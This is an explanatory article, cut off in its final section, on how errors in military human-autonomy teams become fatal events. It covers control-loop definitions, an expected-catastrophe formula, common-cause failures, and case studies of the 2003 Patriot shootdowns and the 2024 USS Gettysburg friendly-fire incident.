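# High-Consequence Events in Military Human-Autonomy Teams: Detection, Response and Safeguards

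## High-consequence events, human-autonomy teams and military command

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous system that have distinct roles, depend on each other's work and share a task. Armed forces use such teams to fly, scout, find targets and plan operations. The autonomous system, or autonomous teammate, chooses some of its own actions. It may be a drone that searches a valley for a platoon, an uncrewed aircraft that flies beside a piloted fighter, or software that proposes courses of action to a headquarters. Most mistakes in such a team do little harm. For example, a drone may take a poor route and turn round when somebody notices. High-consequence events are the small number of mistakes that kill people within seconds and that nobody can undo.

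People still do most of the jobs in a drone crew. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Autonomy takes over some of these jobs and leaves the rest to people, so the errors that matter often come from the team rather than from the machine alone.

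### Automation, autonomy and the machine as teammate

Automation does a narrow job that its designers fixed in advance. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions. It pursues a goal, adapts to changing demands and may cope with situations it was not designed for. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot who sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot will balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of his trusted wingman, although his life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases. He can easily verify what the autopilot does, but he has to trust that the drone will help him when he needs it.

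Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy is not sharp. All these machines run algorithms, so whether one counts as autonomous depends partly on how well the human working with it can predict it. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, took a different approach in its 2021 study of military teams. The study's chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* defines autonomy by function, in terms of whom a system is independent of and what it can do independently. A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects danger has high autonomy for that action, while a soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for his. Lyons and colleagues' test would class the spacecraft's shutdown as automation. The committee's definition is more useful for safety because a single drone can have wide freedom over its route and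 none over its weapon.

A tool becomes a teammate through interdependence. The committee observes that an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but none of them has capabilities that interlock with the soldier's or shares any understanding with the soldier. Several soldiers who each report to the same officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. The definitions in the research literature are all based on interdependence. In 2007, Cuevas and colleagues described people and AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task, and in 2018, McNeese and colleagues described people and autonomous agents that function as a coordinated unit. A 2020 literature review by O'Neill and colleagues added that each machine should have a distinct role and that its human partners should recognise it as a member of the team.

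The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling machines teammates. He argues that talk of a perfect teammate will leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and he would rather have designers think of supertools, tele-bots or active appliances, names that make clear that the machine serves human goals. There is also a moral objection, since a drone cannot answer for its actions as a full member of a team can.

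The National Academies committee replied that armies have long worked with dogs, birds and other animals, so members of a military team have never had to be human. What each member must do, know and contribute matters more. The committee also denied that calling a machine a teammate makes it equal to a person in agency, responsibility or authority, and it admitted that the AI systems of 2021 fell well short of what a good teammate needs. This reply concedes a good deal. It defends "teammate" as a description of how work is divided, and Shneiderman's warning about misplaced expectations still applies to that use of the word.

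The committee's view of military teams follows from the same limited sense of the word. It holds that humans should be in charge because they carry legal and moral responsibility and because people perform better when they stay engaged. A mixed team will outperform people or machines working alone only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: its human members must be able to understand and predict the machine, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from what it supplies, and control it in time.

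### What command adds

A civilian research team can argue about its goals more freely than a military team can. Lyons and colleagues point out that a military human-autonomy team takes its broad objectives from its service, so the machine has to reason only about nearby goals within a hierarchy that somebody else has set.

The chain of command is the line of authority that runs from a senior commander down to each soldier. Orders travel down it and reports travel up. Orders come with two kinds of guidance, commander's intent and rules of engagement. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce, which allows subordinates to act sensibly once the plan has broken down. Rules of engagement set out when, against whom and within what limits a force may fight. For example, a commander might intend to stop rockets falling on a town, while the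 rules of engagement forbid firing at any vehicle the unit has not positively identified. Software can encode much of such a rule as a boundary, a time limit or a list of permitted targets. Intent is harder to encode because it is useful in situations the written plan does not cover.

US policy on autonomous weapons relies on both ideas. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to an unarmed scout drone or a planning program that is not itself a weapon, even though their mistakes may pass along the chain of command and lead to an attack.

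Delegated authority is permission to act, or to stop an action, that a commander has given in advance to a subordinate or a machine. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines the roles involved. A "command entity" is always a human in a position of authority. A "control entity", which may be a human or software, operates the system while the command entity's authorisation lasts. The command entity can withdraw or transfer that authorisation. A control entity can also authorise another control entity, so on paper the delegation may run through several layers of software beneath one human. The guide allows a control entity to consent to the release of a weapon, but only if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand.

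### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can stop it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's broader category of autonomous weapons includes both supervised and unsupervised weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has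 activated them. These definitions appear in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

None of the labels determines how much time a person has. The semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, so a human can be in the loop when the target is selected but have no control afterwards. Just Security gives the example of a brigade launching a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves open whether the approval extends to a single tank that may not have belonged to the formation.

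By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A NATO working group went further in 2019, in work that the National Academies committee summarises. Boardman and Butcher wrote there that meaningful control requires a person to have freedom of choice, a way to influence the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. If a machine fires two seconds after it finds a target and its supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the supervisor is nominally on the loop but cannot make an informed decision before the machine fires.

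The same weapon can also be classified under different levels of human control. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every target, which puts a human in the loop. Analysts also disagree about whether any weapon has taken the human out of the loop altogether. Just Security describes Russia's V2U drone as reportedly able to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator control. CSIS judges that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, though Russia has come closest with the V2U.

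US doctrine is moving along this scale toward less direct human control. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the change as a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

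### What makes an event high-consequence

"High-consequence event" is a descriptive phrase, not a term of doctrine, and the glossary of Directive 3000.09 has no entry for it. The nearest military usage is in the Royal Australian Air Force, which trains intelligence staff in "high consequence decision-making", a programme for any setting in which an error could be catastrophic. The programme's textbook, *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017), is built around cases such as the following three, in all of which people made the decision to fire: the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed 290 people; American fighters shot down American Black Hawk helicopters with 26 people on board; and an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma centre in Kunduz, where 42 people died.

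*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) treats a system as high-stakes when errors have severe consequences, uncertainty or time pressure is high, and oversight has little chance of reversing an error.

Severity is the size of the harm. Irreversibility means that no later action can restore what the team has lost, as with a death. While these two describe the outcome, uncertainty describes the decision, in which people cannot tell in time whether the action they face is a mistake. Shortness of time makes uncertainty dangerous because it prevents them from finding out. Without any one of these elements, the problem is of a different kind. A bad forecast of spare parts may cost millions over a year, but staff have months to correct it. A surveillance drone that freezes for ten seconds gives nobody time to react, but it usually does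 no harm.

The relevant period runs from when someone could first notice the error to when the harm becomes irreversible. The error may have occurred much earlier. Charles Vandepeer, who wrote the foreword to Maclean's book, says the best time for prevention is long before the crisis. He warns that people who leave the thinking to the last minute will probably find that the decision has already been made.

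Severity is the only one of these elements with an official scale, which is set out in MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety. System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a design and reduces them. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, gives the latest version as revision E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*, a standards seller's listing, marks the same version as current. Revision E, first issued in 2012, has four severity categories, and any one of the harms listed for a category is enough to place a hazard in it. The sums of money listed are from the 2012 text.

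| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
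| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Engineers assign the category by the harm a hazard could do, so a hazard can belong in category 1 before it has hurt anyone. The scale suits equipment better than war because it puts one death and 290 deaths in the same category and does not measure how long a crew has to react. It also leaves out political consequences, so an incident that injures nobody but brings two states close to fighting would rank as negligible.

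### Error, failure, near miss and event

In a hypothetical case, an armed drone works with an operator, a commander and a ground patrol. Its task is to find a truck-mounted rocket launcher, but it misclassifies a civilian lorry carrying pipes as one.

The wrong label is an error, and if the operator then confirms it, he also makes an error, even if he has followed every procedure. The Department of Defense's guidance on human factors uses a definition from the researchers Senders and Moray, under which an action is an error if the actor did not intend it, if it was undesirable by some set of rules or to an outside observer, or if it helped to push the task or system beyond acceptable limits. The last criterion applies even if the operator acted in good faith.

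The error becomes a failure when the drone sends the label to the operator as a target, because the team has then lost a function it relies on. In Directive 3000.09, "failure" covers any real or perceived loss of intended function, whether from human error, a coding mistake, jamming, a decoy or a situation nobody foresaw. A finer division helps when studying teams. In an autonomy failure, the autonomous teammate itself decides, understands or acts wrongly, as the drone does here. In an automation failure, the supporting equipment breaks down, as when the drone identifies the vehicle correctly but the operator's video freezes.

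A barrier is any check, rule or device that can stop an error before it causes harm. The operator's look through a second camera is a barrier, and so is the rule that the commander must approve the attack. Runtime assurance is a technical barrier, a separate and simpler mechanism that monitors an autonomous controller and takes over before the controller crosses a safety limit, for instance when the drone is about to leave its permitted area. It may then put the drone into a fail-safe state, which the designers chose to limit harm when something is wrong. The right state depends on the situation. According to the Department of Defense's safety guide, "weapons armed" is unsafe in storage and transport but acceptable during an attack.

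Barriers that share a weakness give less protection than the same number of independent ones. Suppose an old entry in an intelligence database wrongly places a launcher on that road, and the drone, the operator and the commander all consult it. That one record then defeats all three checks, which is called a common-cause failure. Automation bias can do similar damage. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, despite evidence against it, and an operator with this bias will glance at the pipes and see rocket tubes. An operator with calibrated trust relies on the drone as far as its reliability in the present situation warrants, which may be a great deal in open desert and very little in a town full of lorries.

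The sequence ends as a near miss if the operator recognises the pipes and refuses to fire, or if he fires and the missile fails to leave its rail. The lorry driver survives in both cases, but in the first a barrier worked, while in the second every barrier failed and he survived by luck. An investigator who counts both as proof of a safe system will be badly wrong about the second. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (2023) warns that the hidden weaknesses behind the gravest class of accident are often present in similar near misses, and it asks investigators to analyse both with equal rigour.

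If the missile hits the lorry, the result is a high-consequence event.

### The main kinds of event

Policy covers unintended engagements more fully than other high-consequence events. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The operator in the lorry case meant to hit the vehicle on his screen but did not mean to hit a civilian lorry, so the definition is useful only if intention refers to the kind of target and not just the particular vehicle. Fire on friendly troops is also an unintended engagement. The department's safety guide lists the accidental release of a weapon separately, since a missile that drops off a wing into an empty field is a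 mishap even though it hits nobody.

A missed threat is the opposite error, in which the drone labels a real launcher as a lorry and rockets land on the patrol. The safety guide's five example mishaps do not name this case, though one of them, degraded performance, could cover it. The omission matters because a drone that requires more evidence before it labels anything a launcher will spare more lorries but also overlook more launchers. The directive acknowledges this trade-off when it explains that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk to its lowest level by never engaging targets.

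The guide's list includes collisions, which even an unarmed system can cause. An uncrewed aircraft flying close to a piloted one can kill the crew with a single misjudged turn, so the guide tells programme offices to put the safety of personnel first in any system meant to work alongside crewed vehicles.

Unwanted escalation occurs when the team's action widens or intensifies a conflict against the wishes of its own government. A drone might pursue a target across a border, or shoot down an aircraft that was only watching. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that AI researchers and international organisations have long feared that such weapons could quickly escalate wars. Escalation depends on how the other side interprets the act, so testing the machine alone cannot measure the danger.

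In a seizure, an adversary gains control of the system. The Department of Defense's guide lists as a concern an unmanned system that obeys enemy operators or other unauthorised parties, and one of its design rules is that the system should carry out valid commands only from its authorised controller. Jamming is a lesser intrusion because it cuts the drone off from its own side without giving the enemy control. Unlike the other kinds of event, a seizure is a loss in itself and can also lead to the others, because an enemy who controls an armed drone can crash it, keep it for study or use it to attack the patrol that launched it. The start of a seizure may look to the operator like an ordinary lost link.

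## How one error becomes a catastrophe

An error does harm only after it has passed through the rest of the team. In the lorry case, the drone's wrong label had to reach the operator and then the commander before anyone fired, and either of them could have stopped it. The number of catastrophes therefore depends on how many dangerous errors a team makes and how many it notices and stops in time. This number is easy to calculate if each check fails independently of the others, but in the best-documented accidents, one fault disabled several checks at once.

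### Following an error from machine to person

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a cycle, the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is, chooses what to do and does it, then starts again. In 2022, LaMonica, Drnec and Miller applied the loop to human-machine teams in military aviation command. They gave the person and the machine a loop each and marked where the two loops exchange information. The loops may run at very different speeds, so a machine may have acted several times on information that its human partner is still trying to understand.

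Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, of the British firm Synoptix, turned this model into a procedure for designers to use before they build anything, in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. The analyst draws the team's work as a diagram with a separate lane for each member and marks every arrow that crosses from one lane to another. Whatever one member sends arrives at the other's "observe" step. For each arrow, the analyst goes through a general list of ways the exchange can fail and restates the relevant ones for the specific system. The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

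Their list for a machine that gives information to a person has six types of failure. The drone examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Failure type | What the analyst asks | Example with an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output for a given kind of input? | The drone labels vehicles well in open desert and badly in towns |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a persistent pattern? | It nearly always takes lorries carrying pipes for rocket launchers |
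| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | It labels one image "lorry" and then, shown the image again, "launcher" |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A shadow across the load switches the label |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle doubtful inputs, and does it report its own confidence? | A guess from a blurred image reaches the operator looking like a firm identification |
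| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for? | In a dust storm the labels become worthless instead of slightly worse |

Accuracy and bias are easy to confuse. Two drones that each mislabel one vehicle in twenty are equally accurate, even if one makes its errors at random and the other makes them only on lorries carrying pipes. The second drone is far more dangerous on a road to a building site, where many lorries carry pipes, though its operator can also learn to distrust it there.

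The paper separately considers whether the person is using the output as the designer intended. The person may instead misuse it, abuse it or ignore it, which the paper calls disuse.

The worked example is an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends changes to the runway schedule. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI system each work out where the aircraft could fit into the landing sequence, and the controller then follows his own plan or accepts the system's. The example focuses on the moment when the recommendation appears on his screen. The recommendation may keep changing, make no sense to him, or take him too long to understand.

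They trace the incomprehensible recommendation to two possible causes. The traffic data may be at the edge of what the designers planned for, which is a robustness failure, or the recommended sequence may shift with every small change in the data, which is a stability failure. The immediate effect is only lost time, which cancels the benefit of having the system. The harm grows if this keeps happening, because the controller may stop reading the recommendations and miss a good one, or may start accepting them without understanding them. These errors are opposites, so a manager who corrects the first by urging controllers to rely on the system more will encourage the second.

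Some designs damp a failure as it spreads, and others amplify it. A warning light that turns green above a reading of 50 and red below it will flicker whenever the reading hovers around 50. The flicker stops if the light turns green only above 55 and red again only below 45, a design engineers call hysteresis. Two unstable components in a row amplify a failure because the second exaggerates the jumps of the first.

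Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed method for the tracing, and their single example, an invented airport, cannot show that their procedure finds more hazards than older ones. None of the six types on their list concerns time, although two of the three failures in the example involve a controller who cannot understand the output soon enough. This gap matters for high-consequence events, and they name time-dependency as a subject for later work.

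### Expected catastrophes

Tracing identifies the routes by which an error can spread. Estimating how often one will get all the way through takes a little arithmetic:

expected catastrophes = N × p × h × (1 − d × r)

A team takes N actions, and a share p of them are errors. A share h of those errors are dangerous, meaning that each would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. A person or device detects a dangerous error with probability d, and the team then stops the detected error in time with probability r. A dangerous error therefore causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − d × r.

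Suppose a hypothetical team takes 20,000 actions in a campaign with an error rate of 0.001, so it makes about 20 errors. If 5% of errors are dangerous (h = 0.05), about one of the 20 would be dangerous. If the team detects 90% of dangerous errors and stops 80% of those it detects, it stops 72% of all dangerous errors. That leaves an expected 0.28 catastrophes per campaign, or about 28 in 100 campaigns.

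If the team buys better sensors and raises detection from 0.9 to 0.99, the figure falls to about 0.21. If it instead raises the chance of stopping a detected error from 0.8 to 0.95, the figure falls to about 0.15. Better stopping does more here mainly because it had more room to improve. Even perfect detection would leave 0.2, because the team would still fail to stop a fifth of the errors it detects. A team that noticed only half its dangerous errors but stopped nearly all of those would gain more from better detection. Halving the error rate would reduce the original 0.28 to 0.14 without changing detection or stopping.

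The chance of stopping an error also depends on how early it is detected. An alarm that sounds two seconds before impact counts as a detection but gives the team almost no chance to act, so a designer can raise d by adding late alarms without saving anyone. The formula also treats all dangerous errors as equally easy to notice, which is optimistic. A civilian lorry that looks very like a launcher is more likely than most vehicles to draw fire, and the same resemblance makes the mistake harder to spot.

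### Checks that fail together

In safety cases, analysts often multiply the failure rates of several checks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drone's software, the operator and the commander each miss one dangerous error in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error one time in a thousand. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a common-cause failure, such as the old database entry in the lorry case, fools all three. The share of errors that all three miss is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 21 in a thousand. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same miss rate would cut the share tenfold if all failures were independent, but if that reviewer consults the same database, it falls only to about 20 in a thousand.

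Where reviewers get their information is therefore a better guide to safety than how many reviewers there are. The 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which press reports blame partly on outdated intelligence, raises the same problem.

A common cause can also lie outside the system. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose designers had prepared for an earthquake, a loss of power and a flood. In 2011 an offshore earthquake cut the mains power and also sent waves more than 40 feet high over the plant's 30-foot flood walls, disabling 12 of its 13 backup generators. Each protection made sense against its own hazard, but the backup power depended on the flood walls.

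### Speed, tight coupling and identical software

In his report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This potential grows with the danger of the task, the delay before correction, the speed of the weapon's engagements, the ammunition it carries and the area it can reach.

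He compares four weapons that attack radars, supposing that each has the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a pilot has picked out. It may hit the wrong target, but the pilot can then stop firing. The Harpy, a munition that circles while it searches for a radar to dive into, stays up for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, but the crew may be unable to recall those already in the air. A hypothetical drone that needs permission before each shot would make about as few mistakes as the HARM. Without that requirement, the same drone could go on attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

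A person supervising a weapon can reduce the damage only if he can keep up with it. Scharre compares the supervisor of a very fast system to an inattentive driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic. Tight coupling causes a similar problem, because a failure in one component spreads to the next with so little delay or slack that nobody has time to work out what is happening. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Regulators have since relied on circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a halt.

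Opposing forces may also push each other to act faster. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that the need to fight at machine speed could raise the risk of unintended escalation, which can be accidental or inadvertent. Escalation is accidental when a state never meant to commit the act, for instance because a weapon malfunctioned. It is inadvertent when the state meant to act but did not know it was crossing a line its opponent cared about. A slower tempo helps in both cases because it gives each side time to explain.

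A software flaw can affect every machine that runs the same code. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had thought to test that crossing. Scharre's argument about fleets is based on the difference between this kind of failure and human error. People make mistakes in their own ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same one at once.

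The formula gives only an average, so it doesn't show this danger. An expected value of 0.28 could mean a 28% chance of one wrong engagement or a 0.28% chance of a hundred in the same afternoon, and a hundred could cause a commander to lose a war.

But Scharre probably overstates how much human variety protects an army. Armies train people to respond alike, and by 2003 the US Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their equipment.

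### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system in which a radar and a computer find, classify and track targets for missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The US Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the missiles caused damage. In the same weeks, Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

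The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew on the ground saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

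The inquiry found something wrong at nearly every point where the battery took in information:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were very broad. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The aircraft had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew did not know that they needed them.
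- IFF also has a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.
- The planners who set the aircraft's route home had not taken account of where the Patriots were and where they could fire.

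The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The formula's r might have been high if the crew had used more of their minute, but their training discouraged that.

Scharre describes the accident as the failure of three separate and independent systems: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator. The Ministry of Defence summary does not support the word "independent", because the safeguards depended heavily on one transponder and one radio link. The computer used the absence of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew's own check was to look for the same reply, so the failed transponder misled both. The missing communications equipment also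 deprived the crew of the air picture and, the board believed, may have made it harder for them to obtain the missing codes.

In the American investigation, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news item. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes. Transponders will always fail occasionally, so the British account is more useful for prevention because it explains why this failure was enough to kill two people.

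According to Scharre, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 a day after the Tornado shootdown. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it, but nobody died.

The second fatal shootdown came on 2 April, after commanders had ordered Patriots into standby to prevent automatic firing. It killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18C back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries.

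Accounts of this accident differ. In Scharre's version, a Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, perhaps from radars placed closer together than usual or otherwise set up unusually. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready. He did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, in which switching to ready amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor may have locked onto White's aircraft because the aircraft was nearby, but Army investigators could not establish why it hit him.

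Central Command's published summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, gives people a larger part in the error. Two batteries reported detecting an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered one of them to launch status. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the operators at both batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. According to a later Center for Naval Analyses study, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking the evidence for himself, which would be automation bias. In Scharre's account, the operator did not realise that he was approving anything.

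In each of these versions, the crews believed in a missile that was not there. The command centre had two reports of it, which must have looked like confirmation. But if interference between radars created the track, both reports may have had the same cause, in which case the second added little evidence.

The number of friendly aircraft also worked against the crews. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the Defense Science Board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even one wrong engagement per million observations, a rate that any test programme would struggle to measure, would produce several over a few million observations. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the 11 times that Patriots engaged anything. A pilot planning a flight needs the first figure, but a crew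 deciding whether to fire needs the second, because it measures how often the targets that crews engaged turned out to be friendly.

The board also found that the IFF system's poor performance was already known from many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It asked for more operator control and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later changed its procedures, and by about 2020 crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. According to Brookings, they still typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. In 2003 the equipment or its crews had misclassified the aircraft as these two types of missile, so manual mode helps only if the computer has already classified an aircraft as an aircraft.

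Operators failed to prevent either shootdown, but they regained control afterwards. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft. His argument is persuasive for the Tornado, since other aircraft would sooner or later have descended towards a battery with a broken transponder. It is weaker for the F/A-18, because Scharre thinks such an unusual accident would probably not have recurred.

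### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

More than twenty years after the Tornado accident, the US Navy had a similar one at sea. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking them with drones and missiles. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser fired at two of the carrier's own F/A-18s as they returned to the carrier to land. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reconstructs the events from the Navy's investigation.

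The first crew saw the missile launch and thought it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, seconds before it struck. Rescuers recovered both crew members. The second crew lit their afterburners and stayed in the aircraft. They saw the incoming missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

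Gettysburg's team believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. They had labelled the two jets "unknown", and the captain took them for anti-ship missiles. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had a long record of faults. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. A helicopter landing on the cruiser had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the engagements, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The lack of an IFF reply is evidence of an enemy only if the system is working, so because the watch team did not know about the fault, each unidentified jet looked more threatening than it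 was.

The IFF fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the Navy had found the underlying software problem "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system its cruisers and destroyers share. Scharre warned about this kind of replicated flaw, although this one removed a safeguard from many ships and did not make them all fire.

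People noticed the error soon after the shooting began. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly tracks where the supposed missile had been. Yet for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire or abort an engagement. In the formula's terms, d was high and r was close to zero. The warning came too late to save the first jet. Whether it could have protected the second is harder to judge, because the cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators concluded the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. The delay also left other aircraft at risk for minutes after the first warning.

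The Navy placed most of the blame on people. Its investigators called the captain's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent and found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion, and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

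The machines failed in different ways in the two cases. The Patriot's computer misidentified its target, which comes close to an autonomy failure in the sense used here, although a Patriot was not considered a teammate in 2003. On Gettysburg, the equipment mainly failed to supply information, which is an automation failure, and people relied on a wrong assumption instead.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

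Accident researchers have long disagreed about whether better crews and equipment could prevent all accidents like these shootdowns. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have catastrophes however well people run them, because they are both tightly coupled and so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. His main example was Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Then a relief valve stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the open one.

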